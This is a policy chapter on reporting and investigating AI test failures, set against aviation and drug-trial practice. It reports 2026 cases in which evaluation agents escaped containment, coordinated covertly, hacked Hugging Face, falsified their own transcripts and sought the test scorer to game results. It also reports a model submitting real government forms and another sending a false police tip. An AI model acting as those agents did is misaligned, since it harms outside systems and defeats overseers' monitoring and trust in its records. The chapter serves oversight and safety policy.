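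Developers report near misses to a body other than the one that licenses their tests. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. The FAA then set up a scheme for reporting near misses, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over pilots, has run the scheme since 1976.

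NASA removes names and other identifying details before it publishes a report. The FAA also agrees not to fine or suspend a pilot who broke a rule but reported it to NASA within ten days. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or a pilot whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

In drug trials, a company must tell the FDA within seven days of first learning of an unexpected reaction that kills a volunteer or threatens their life, if the drug may have caused it. For other serious, unexpected reactions, it has 15 days from when it determines that the case qualifies for reporting. Only the seven-day period runs while the company is deciding whether the drug may have been responsible. The company must also warn every doctor who is testing the drug and report worrying results from animal studies, which can reveal a danger before it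 hurts a volunteer.

An order from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, requires companies to report crashes that happen while an automated driving system is in use or within 30 seconds of its use. In June 2025, NHTSA relaxed the order to give companies five days, instead of one, to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or put someone in hospital. Companies report lesser crashes monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. The order doesn't cover near misses, such as a driverless car swerving and narrowly missing a cyclist. A short deadline also does little good if the report omits the main fact, as Cruise's first reports did when they left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

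### What the AI laws require

The frontier AI laws of California, New York, Illinois and the EU all require incident reporting. Illinois' SB 315 takes much the same approach as California's law. The table sets out the duties in California, New York and the EU.

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", which the law defines narrowly | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
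| California's SB 53, urgent cases | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Much the same incidents as in California | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
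| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | AI Office |
| | Death | 10 days | AI Office |
| | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office |

The Code of Practice explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, signatories must send updates on an incident at least every four weeks until they resolve it, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must describe the chain of events, analyse the root cause and list the corrective measures.

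California requires much less. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a report must give the date and nature of the incident and indicate whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. A developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

Other developers will learn little from these reports. CalMatters (2025) explains that the public can't obtain them through records requests, and that even the copies for the legislature and the governor may have trade secrets blacked out. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish a summary, which *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* describes as annual and anonymised. A developer that uses the same faulty contractor as the company in the report might wait a year for a hint of the problem, much as TWA's pilots never heard United's warning.

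### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, Mission Local reported. The law's definition of a critical safety incident shows why officials could reach that conclusion. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
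- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The breach injured nobody and fell far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed no customer content except five datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

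The fourth kind is the closest fit because it requires no injury. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI's evaluation measured hacking, so the exclusion may not have applied. The state could have argued that agents able to escape and attack another company had shown a higher catastrophic risk. But the developer makes this judgement first, and a developer that has just lost control of its agents has a strong incentive to find that the risk hasn't materially changed.

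New York's shorter deadline would probably have made no difference, since its law covers much the same events. The EU's Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if no one is hurt. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from GovAI, points out that OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the breach.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under other laws, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators of more than 80. IBTimes UK cautions that the larger figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta also accused the company of not giving detailed information about dozens of other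 incidents.

OpenAI replied that the California attorney general's lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The objection has merit, because when disclosure is voluntary, the developer that discloses the most can look the worst. Requiring all developers to report under the same rules would make them easier to compare.

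### The federal practices of 16 October 2026

The ten practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October cover events that California's law leaves out. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

| Stage | Practice | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Give agents as little access as possible, and expect them to find misconfigurations |
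| | 2. Staff and organisation | Run drills, score incidents by severity, give outsiders a way to report problems and assess risks before each test |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Watch the model, its software, its machine and the network, and plant decoys that reveal an escaped agent |
| | 4. Securing the monitors | Keep agents away from the logs, and try to defeat the monitors before an agent does |
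| Respond | 5. Evidence | Preserve weights, logs and blocked actions, and have people check the key facts |
| | 6. Shutdown | Stop the affected runs, pause similar agents and cancel any passwords they obtained |
| Recover | 7. Containment | Rebuild from verified copies, and show that the new controls would have caught the incident |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those it only passed through |
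| | 9. Government | Meet legal duties, then voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA |
| | 10. The public | Share details, where appropriate, as early as feasible |

In a control incident, an agent breaks explicit or implicit limits meant either to define its task or to keep it under human oversight. A near miss requires only a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. In a conventional cybersecurity incident, someone attacks a computer system, whereas in a control incident the AI system itself causes the trouble. The agencies' examples include an agent that makes payments, contacts outsiders or moves machinery without permission.

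Control incidents exclude actions that an adversary directed, for example through commands hidden in a web page. A developer might address adversary-directed actions by filtering what the agent reads, but address control incidents by changing how it trains the agent. The developer may need weeks to find out which problem it has, so a reporting form should allow the answer "not yet known".

TechRadar's article criticises the exclusion from the victims' point of view. It also objects that the practices tell a developer to cancel only the credentials it controls. If an agent has created an account on a victim's system, the victim has to find and remove it.

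The practices are voluntary, and the document states that it is not legal or compliance guidance. National Law Review nevertheless expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, and to influence contracts and the questions insurers ask. The practices could therefore carry some weight in court after an accident, but they won't make a reluctant developer report a near miss that nobody else has noticed.

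NIST plans to issue more guidance on incidents involving agents and to examine what information AI incident reports need. Its plan sets no deadlines, MeriTalk reports. Participants at NIST's May workshop wanted common reporting formats and clearer notification clauses in contracts, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. A Senate bill could create an exception to the voluntary approach: it would require big suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, The Vanguard USA reports.

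### The White House's demand for immediate disclosure

A week before the agencies published their practices, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents involving their models immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that this followed a disclosure by Anthropic. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. In May and August, it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Anthropic itself reported this to the government.

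At its first formal meeting a few days later, the Force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. Hoefer wrote in early November that the government was still building this process. The Force is looking at a wider range of events than the October practices cover, including jailbreaks, in which a person tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards.

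Until Congress passes a law or Michael's process sets out terms, compliance with the demand depends on the companies wanting to keep good relations with the White House. The word "immediately" also leaves unclear when the reporting period begins. This is rarely in doubt in aviation, because an operator usually knows at once that its aircraft has crashed. Anthropic's model submitted its first visa applications in May, but the company did not disclose them until October.

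### Slow to detect or slow to notify

The time between an incident and the first warning to outsiders includes the time the developer takes to notice the incident and the time it then takes to tell someone. The first depends mostly on how well the developer monitors its tests, and the second is the developer's choice. Three cases from 2026 show why an authority should measure them separately.

| Incident | Time to detect | Time to notify |
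|---|---|---|
| An Anthropic model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police, 18 July | 72 days, until late September | Police learned of it in early October |
| OpenAI's agents breach Australia's Medicare portal | Part of an 84-day total | The rest of the 84 days |
| Google's Gemini breaches three companies, May | Up to about two months, if Google first learned of it from its contractor in late July | Public confirmation about four months after the breach |

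The figures for days and months come from TechRadar's article, whose author sells security products, but Hoefer's account of the Philadelphia case agrees with them. Police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip. Anthropic took nearly all of that time to detect it, then reported it fairly quickly.

In the Gemini case, Irregular, the contractor that ran the test environment, said it told Google and three other developers about the shared fault in late July. If so, at least a month probably passed before Google confirmed the breaches publicly. Google may have needed some of that time to investigate, and it could have warned the three companies privately before then. In the Australian case, the 84-day total doesn't show whether OpenAI needed better monitoring or a stricter deadline.

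All the American deadlines in the first table run from when the developer discovers an incident or determines that one has occurred. If a 72-hour rule like New York's had covered the false tip, Anthropic could have told the police on 1 October, 75 days after the tip, and still met the deadline. A very short deadline could discourage a developer from searching its logs, because the time limit doesn't start until the developer finds something.

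A test licence could limit both the time a developer takes to notice an incident and the time it takes to report it. It could require the developer to review the record of every run within two days and to report any reportable incident within one more day, so the authority would hear within three days if the review caught the incident. If the review missed it, the reporting period could start when a competent reviewer should have noticed it. Developers would sometimes dispute that date, but the rule would remove the advantage of not looking for incidents.

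Investigators can also lose evidence when notice comes late. TechRadar points out that many companies keep logs for only 90 days. An Australian investigator notified after 84 days would have had less than a week to save the oldest entries.

### Near misses

A GovAI brief recommends that reporting laws cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Covering incidents at these stages would close the gap left by the AI Kill Switch Act, which excludes structured testing. The brief also calls for more reliable ways to trace an action to a particular agent, which would help a victim who finds an intruder but doesn't know which company to contact.

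Near misses are worth reporting mainly because they are more common than harmful incidents. Suppose four developers use the same faulty contractor and each has ten escapes a year, of which one in 40 harms an outsider. After three months, the four will have had about ten escapes in total. The chance that none of them caused harm is (39/40)¹⁰, or about 78%, so an authority that receives reports only of harm would probably have heard nothing. If developers also had to report near misses, it would have about ten reports that mention the same contractor.

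It is hard to decide what counts as a near miss. The invented company's gateway may block dozens of unapproved connections a day, and each could count as a foreseeable risk of an incident. If the company reported every one, the authority would soon stop reading the reports. It would be better to report blocked attempts as a monthly total, and to report an event separately if only one barrier, or luck, prevented the harm. The attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project during the UK institute's July tests would qualify for a separate report, because one person's refusal stopped it.

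*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses as incidents. It draws on nine reporting systems in other safety-critical industries and considers both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) propose combining mandatory and voluntary reports with reports from the public. Public reports would be useful for AI tests because the people an escaped agent disturbs, such as a software maintainer or a police desk officer, may notice it before the developer does.

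### Safe harbours and the risk of shielding negligence

A useful report explains what failed, when the company knew and which precautions it had skipped. Hoefer notes that this is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor would most want. National Law Review advises companies to consider having a lawyer direct their investigations so they can keep the results confidential in court. This advice is sensible for a company, but following it makes candid reports less likely.

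GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours, which are legal protections for companies that report early and candidly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* would go further by protecting companies from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back in instalments as long as they take part in good faith.

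The objection to immunity is that it can shield negligence. A developer could run a test it knew to be unsafe, report the damage promptly and avoid paying for it. If California had offered full immunity in exchange for a report, Bonta might have had no case against OpenAI, even if his allegations are true. Full immunity would also be unfair to victims, who never agreed to the test or to giving up their claims.

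The law could bar an authority from using a company's report of an incident or near miss to punish it, while still allowing regulators and courts to prove the same facts from logs, e-mails and witnesses. The company would get some benefit from being candid, and victims could still claim compensation. The protection should lapse if the report is late or misleading, or if the company already knew about the fault and carried on.

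Even this weaker protection should be narrower for a company than for a pilot. A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA usually gained nothing from the mistake and was on board when it happened. An AI developer may have saved weeks by skipping a check, while strangers bore the risk. A reasonable compromise would protect reports of near misses fairly generously but give reports of harm little protection from fines. The developer has to report harm anyway, and victims may report it too, whereas a near miss may stay secret unless somebody inside the company volunteers it.

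The person who notices an incident or near miss may be an employee whose managers would prefer not to report it. Kodama and Chen explain that SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing risk if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. California also protects all employees who report a breach of the law. But an engineer who reports a near miss that is neither catastrophic nor illegal may have neither protection, so a test licence should protect anyone who reports an event it covers.

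### Three reports from the invented company

Suppose the invented company is in stage 3, with ten copies of its agent running behind a gateway that allows 40 websites. On the afternoon of 4 March, one of them reaches an accounting firm's file server and copies a customer file. A reviewer notices at 09:20 the next morning. SB 53 would not require the company to report this, because nobody was hurt and there was no sign of catastrophic risk, but the company's licence requires a report at 24 hours, another at 15 days and a final report.

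| | 24 hours | 15 days | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Our agent copied a file from a server outside its approved list at 14:10 on 4 March. | The agent used a link-preview tool on an approved website to fetch files from other sites. The gateway saw only the approved site. | We had checked all 40 addresses, but not what the tools on those sites could reach. An engineer raised this in February and nobody followed it up. |
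| Who is affected | One accounting firm, which we telephoned at 10:05 on 5 March. The file seems to hold about 200 people's details. | The firm's log shows two files and 340 people. Our first figure was wrong. The firm has written to them all. | We found no copies outside our systems. We have paid the firm's costs. |
| What we have done | We stopped all ten copies within four minutes of noticing, disconnected the network and saved the logs and weights. | We searched all 430 runs so far. In two, the agent used the same tool to read public manuals. We are reporting both as near misses. | We blocked the tool and added a second monitor that does not rely on the gateway. When we replayed the run on copied sites, both controls worked. |
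| What we do not know | How the agent got out, whether other runs did the same and whether anyone instructed it. | Why the agent wanted a customer file. We have found no outside instructions. | Whether the agent understood that the server was real. |

The first report explains very little, but it gives the authority enough to decide whether to order a wider halt. It also gives the wrong number of people affected. The company should not be punished for an honest error that it corrects, or it will learn to leave out numbers until it is certain. The second report identifies the route, so the authority could warn other developers on the same day, without naming the company, that link-preview tools can bypass a list of approved sites.

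A lawyer would most want to remove the sentence about the engineer from the final report. Other developers would learn from it that the fault was visible beforehand, and the accounting firm would learn that the company had a warning. The limited protection described above would probably not help, because the company carried on after the warning and an outsider was harmed. The authority could fine the company, and the firm could claim compensation. The company would still be unwise to leave the sentence out, since a court could order it to hand over the engineer's February e-mail, and the authority could suspend its licence for a misleading report.

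## Investigating a failed test

An incident report gives an authority the developer's account of a failure. Somebody then has to check that account and find out why the failure happened. Aviation has the most developed method for this, and the NTSB, the US crash investigator, has used it on the test flight of an experimental spacecraft.

### How the NTSB investigates

After a major crash, the NTSB sends a team under an investigator-in-charge, who takes control of the wreckage and flight recorders. The operator must preserve both until the team arrives. The board can subpoena witnesses and documents, but it can't license an aircraft, fine an airline or order a repair. Its investigation takes priority over those of other federal agencies. The main exception is a crash that somebody seems to have caused deliberately, which the FBI takes over.

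The investigator-in-charge divides the work among specialist groups, for example on engines, structures and the crew's performance. The NTSB is too small to employ an expert on every aircraft, so it admits "parties", which are organisations with useful technical knowledge, such as the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union. An engineer who helped design an engine may join the group that takes it apart. The FAA takes part in every aviation investigation. Parties can't send lawyers or insurers, and they need the board's permission before they tell the public what they have learned.

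Each group records the facts it has established, and the NTSB publishes these factual reports. The parties can correct the facts and submit their own views on the cause, but the board's staff do the analysis. The board members then vote on a final report with findings, a probable cause and recommendations. Nobody has to follow a recommendation, but the transport department must reply formally to any it receives.

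### Keeping the investigation apart from punishment

The NTSB's *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight* (2015) explains that the board does not assign fault or blame, and that federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. In practice, a victim's family can use the board's separate factual reports in court but not its conclusions, so the family has to find its own expert to argue what caused the crash.

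Witnesses are only partly protected, because the FAA or a prosecutor can still use other evidence to pursue them. A safety investigation can also address failures that a prosecution can't, because a prosecutor needs somebody who broke a rule. In the TGN1412 drug trial, the staff had followed an approved plan that was dangerous.

Critics of the party system usually complain that it gives the manufacturer too much influence. The manufacturer sees the evidence early and can suggest which tests to run, while the families who may sue it are excluded from the investigation. RAND studied the system for the NTSB and warned in 1999 that parties facing large lawsuits had a conflict of interest. It urged the board to use more outside experts.

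The National Transportation Safety Board can exclude a party that breaks the rules of an investigation. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash after the company published its own account, though Tesla said it had already withdrawn. A body investigating AI failures would find it harder to exclude a developer, because few people outside the company know how its model and test systems work. It should still let the developer take part, but it needs enough technical staff of its own to continue without the developer's help.

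### SpaceShipTwo

SpaceShipTwo was a rocket plane that Scaled Composites was developing for Virgin Galactic, which planned to sell trips to the edge of space. Scaled was testing it under an experimental permit from the FAA. On 31 October 2014, the plane broke up over the California desert about 13 seconds after its carrier aircraft released it, killing the copilot and seriously injuring the pilot. The NTSB led the investigation, although launch companies often investigate their own failures.

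The craft's tail could swing upwards, or "feather", to steady the craft during re-entry, and locks held the tail down until then. The copilot was supposed to release the locks at 1.4 times the speed of sound, so that the crew would not begin re-entry with a jammed lock. Cockpit video and flight data showed that he released them just after 0.8. At that speed, the forces on the tail overpowered the machinery holding it down, and the tail swung up and the craft broke apart.

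The NTSB looked beyond the copilot's mistake and gave the probable cause as Scaled's failure to consider and protect against a single human error that could have catastrophic results. Time pressure, along with vibration and loads that the copilot had not recently experienced, made the mistake more likely. In its hazard analysis, Scaled had assumed that trained pilots would operate the feather correctly every time. Robert Sumwalt, a board member, said Scaled had "put all their eggs in the basket of the pilots doing it correctly", PBS reported. The copilot had extensive test experience and had unlocked the feather at the right speed in many simulator sessions.

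The NTSB also examined the FAA's permit reviews. FAA rules require an applicant to identify hazards that could result from human error. The FAA granted Scaled's permit in May 2012 and renewed it a year later. Only after the renewal, it decided that Scaled's analysis didn't meet the requirements on software and human error. In July 2013 it waived those requirements, although Scaled had not asked for a waiver. It issued two more waivers in 2014, one in the month of the crash.

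The FAA reasoned that Scaled's other precautions would prevent such errors. The NTSB found that the FAA had not understood whether those precautions would protect against a single catastrophic mistake. FAA managers had also filtered out some of their staff's questions before they reached Scaled, according to Scientific American. The FAA and Scaled began consulting only after the company had built the craft, when changes would have been costly.

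An AI investigator should have the same freedom to examine the authority that approved a test. Otherwise the investigator might blame an engineer for leaving a connection open without asking why the authority approved a test that one open connection could ruin.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but agents had been getting around their limits since May. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August. The "shared service" was an internal store of software the agents could use.

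| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents in training use the shared service to leave one another messages, then to reach the internet. An internal team notices. |
| 26–27 June | Agents in a hacking evaluation gain administrator access to the service. An alert leads staff to the evaluation, but the on-call team advises that it need not stop. |
| 4–7 July | The service fails. Staff discover the intrusion, rebuild the service and resume the evaluations. |
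| 8–10 July | Agents reach the internet again, start a new message board and find exposed Hugging Face passwords and keys. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident. |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to stop the evaluation. The next day it links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role. |

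OpenAI noticed that something was wrong eight days after the break-in began, and told the public two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had already missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Staff had noticed the agents' messages in May and again in June, but in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI fixed the software flaw and restarted the evaluations without dealing with the agents' behaviour.

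OpenAI discovered partly by accident that it was the source of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, explains that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack.

### Who investigated, and what they could see

OpenAI (2026) brought in outsiders, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the models had done. It also invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents the results of that study and was published on the same day as OpenAI's report.

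| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Main questions | How the agents got out, what they did, how training contributed and what to fix | What the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together |
| Period covered | April to late July | 26 June to 13 July |
| Evidence | Its own systems, training records and logs | About 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and talks with nine researchers |
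| Time | About five weeks | Six days on OpenAI's premises, with writing and revision between visits |
| Control over publication | Its own | OpenAI could remove non-public information |

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had limited the outside review to 7–13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the earlier start date in the table, but nearly all the transcripts they saw were from 7 July or later, so they could say little about the missed warnings.

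OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts that it had selected, and later about 285. To see how much was missing, the investigators picked messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and found that the 285 transcripts covered only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. It then supplied a fuller set, which covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. The investigators learned only from this set that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records, and would have missed this if they had stopped after the two days originally planned.

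METR took no payment for the work but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues say that they disclosed anything important that OpenAI removed. They stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other developers from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting decisions. An investigator with a legal right to enter would not have to worry about future invitations.

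### What the agents were trying to do

Each ExploitGym task required an agent to attack a program through one particular flaw. Some of these tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

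OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but roughly 1,200 used the board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and others passed work on or formed teams. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks so the rest could learn from the results.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had searched Hugging Face mostly for data that would show them how the test's automatic scorer worked. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were looking for answers to the test. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

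In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, about 60% were mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts. An AI model sorted the agents, and the investigators had no time to check the results closely. OpenAI's report still describes the agents as looking for solutions online. The difference affects what a developer should fix, because hiding the answers would do little to stop agents that already have them.

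The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to e-mail a researcher because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), but the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

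OpenAI traced some of this behaviour to training, which had rewarded its models for cheating and misusing the systems around them. It had also trained the main model to be highly persistent. This explanation is plausible and OpenAI's training records support it, but METR and Redwood didn't check it because training was outside their scope.

### What remained unanswered

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time, including all eleven that the analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators could not find out why, so nobody knows how much further the attack would have gone. They were not asked to examine OpenAI's safeguards, its response, or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure.

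The investigators also could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had blocked access to it. They had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the evidence, although it was the other model involved in the attack. It sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that a disguised, malicious change to Hugging Face's code was deceptive. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

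Before this review began, METR had proposed a much broader investigation into which training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. The Decoder reports that METR expected this to take weeks or months. The NTSB, by comparison, spent nine months investigating SpaceShipTwo.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

From 2022 to early 2025, the United States had a rough equivalent of the NTSB for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and it started work in February 2022 with 15 members from government and industry. It could study major incidents and recommend changes, but it couldn't compel anyone to give evidence. The members also had other jobs, and some worked for companies with a commercial interest in the board's findings.

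Its best-known report, published in April 2024, was about how hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft key to read the e-mail of senior US officials. The State Department had noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. The board blamed a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft and called the company's security culture inadequate. It also criticised Microsoft for leaving an inaccurate explanation of the theft on its website for months. That June, Microsoft's president accepted responsibility before Congress.

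The report shows that an investigator without a subpoena can still be blunt, at least when the company cooperates. But the board was easy to close. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies. A statute should therefore establish an AI investigator and define its powers.

### How to investigate an AI failure

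The first task is to preserve the evidence. The developer should save the exact model weights, instructions, tools, logs and network settings, and give copies to someone outside the company. Owners of affected systems should save their logs too. Engineers understandably want to rebuild a damaged system quickly, but they should copy it first. When OpenAI rebuilt its shared service in July, the new version started without the old messages. OpenAI says it preserved the old storage, but Wijk and colleagues saw no messages from the ten days before the rebuild.

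Investigators need to check evidence that an agent could access against evidence that it couldn't. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts in the review, though as far as the investigators could tell, only in small and obvious tests. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had also gained enough access to edit it. Network records from a separate machine would show whether a transcript had left something out.

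Investigators then have to put the events in order. The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so Wijk and colleagues estimated the times and checked their method against 20 actions whose exact times OpenAI had retrieved. A developer could avoid this problem by timestamping every action with the same clock.

The next step is to rerun the model in a sealed copy of the test. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same starting point can lead to different actions. If an agent does something harmful in 7% of runs, a single rerun has a 93% chance of missing it. Investigators would need about 42 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. To reproduce a group attack, they would also need to run many agents together. Investigators can't do any of this if the developer has blocked all access to the model, so they need a secure place to run it.

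Reruns are most useful for choosing between explanations. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board if their task was impossible or if they could reason for longer. These two causes are hard to separate, since an agent will probably spend longer on a task it can't solve. Investigators could give some agents impossible tasks with little time and others solvable tasks with plenty, then see which group is more likely to use the message board.

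Finally, investigators should examine the decisions and processes around the test as well as the model. In the Hugging Face case, they would ask why the on-call team let the evaluation continue on 27 June, whether it had the authority to stop it, why the observations from May never reached the people who needed them, and who was under pressure to finish the evaluation. These questions are the closest equivalent to those the NTSB asked about Scaled's hazard analysis. OpenAI says it is still reviewing these processes, but no independent investigator has publicly examined them.

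### Why a model's own explanation is weak evidence

A model questioned after a failed test normally has no memory of the run. If investigators show it the transcript and ask why it acted as it did, it can offer a plausible explanation, but so could a different model that had nothing to do with the incident.

The reasoning that a model writes while it works is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterward, because it comes before the action, but it can still leave out the real cause. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions whose right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave reasons that didn't mention the pattern.

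The written reasoning was still useful in the Hugging Face case, since many agents described their cheating openly. But they seem to have assumed that the scorer would not read their reasoning, and a future model that expects an investigator to read it may be less candid. Investigators should treat a model's explanation as one more theory to test. If an agent wrote that it attacked a server because it thought the server was simulated, investigators can make the server look more or less real and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

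### Investigating the failure at stage 3

On 4 March, one copy of the invented company's agent used a link-preview tool on an approved website to reach an accounting firm's server and copied two customer files. Suppose an independent investigator takes over the next day. The investigator copies the weights and logs the company saved, and asks the accounting firm and the website's owner to save their own records.

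The company, the gateway's supplier and the website's owner each send an engineer to help. The accounting firm gives evidence but does not join as a party, because it has a claim against the company.

According to the logs, the agent was repairing a program that imports customer records. Its instructions mentioned a sample file, but nobody had supplied one. The investigator suspects that the agent went looking for a substitute. Two other possible explanations are that the instructions didn't make the limits clear and that a web page contained a hidden command. To compare the three explanations, the investigator runs the agent 200 times under each set of conditions, using sealed copies of the websites. Each run starts from the point just before the agent used the preview tool.

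| Conditions | Reruns in which the agent took a file from an unapproved site |
|---|---|
| The same as on 4 March | 24 of 200 |
| Sample file supplied | 2 of 200 |
| Clear instruction to stay on the 40 sites | 18 of 200 |
| Web pages replaced with clean versions | 23 of 200 |

The missing file explains most of the behaviour. The clear instruction may have helped a little, but chance alone could easily produce a difference of six. Replacing the web pages made almost no difference, so a hidden command in them is unlikely. These reruns began at the point where the agent was most likely to look elsewhere, so the 12% failure rate in the first row does not apply to stage 3 runs as a whole.

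The investigator then turns to the engineer who had warned about the preview tool in February. The engineer had given the warning to the test director, who was also responsible for keeping the test on schedule. The safety officer was covering two other tests and never saw it. The authority had also made a mistake. Its inspectors had repeated the company's connection tests, but on the application form it had asked only which websites the agent could reach, not what those websites could fetch for it.

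The investigator concludes that the probable cause was the company's failure to consider that an approved website could give the agent access to other systems. The agent searched because a file was missing, and the unanswered warning and the authority's form left its route to those systems open. Neither the company nor the investigator can establish whether the agent understood that the server was real, and the investigator states this in the published report.

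## Corrective action and permission to resume

After a test fails, someone has to decide when testing may resume, often before anyone fully understands the failure. SpaceX's Starship rocket has failed repeatedly since 2023, and each time the FAA has had to decide when it could fly again. OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped and restarted work in 2026, but they judged for themselves when it was safe to continue.

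### Starship's first flight

Starship has two stages, a booster called Super Heavy and an upper stage called the ship. SpaceX first launched them together on 20 April 2023 from Boca Chica, Texas. The foundation under the launch pad broke up at lift-off, and The Texas Tribune's *SpaceX can’t launch another rocket until dozens of fixes are made* (2023) reported that debris and sand rained on sensitive habitat and nearby communities. The rocket then strayed off course and exploded roughly four minutes into flight, about 25 miles up, according to Insurance Journal's *SpaceX’s Starship Probe Ends With 63 Regulatory Fixes* (2023).

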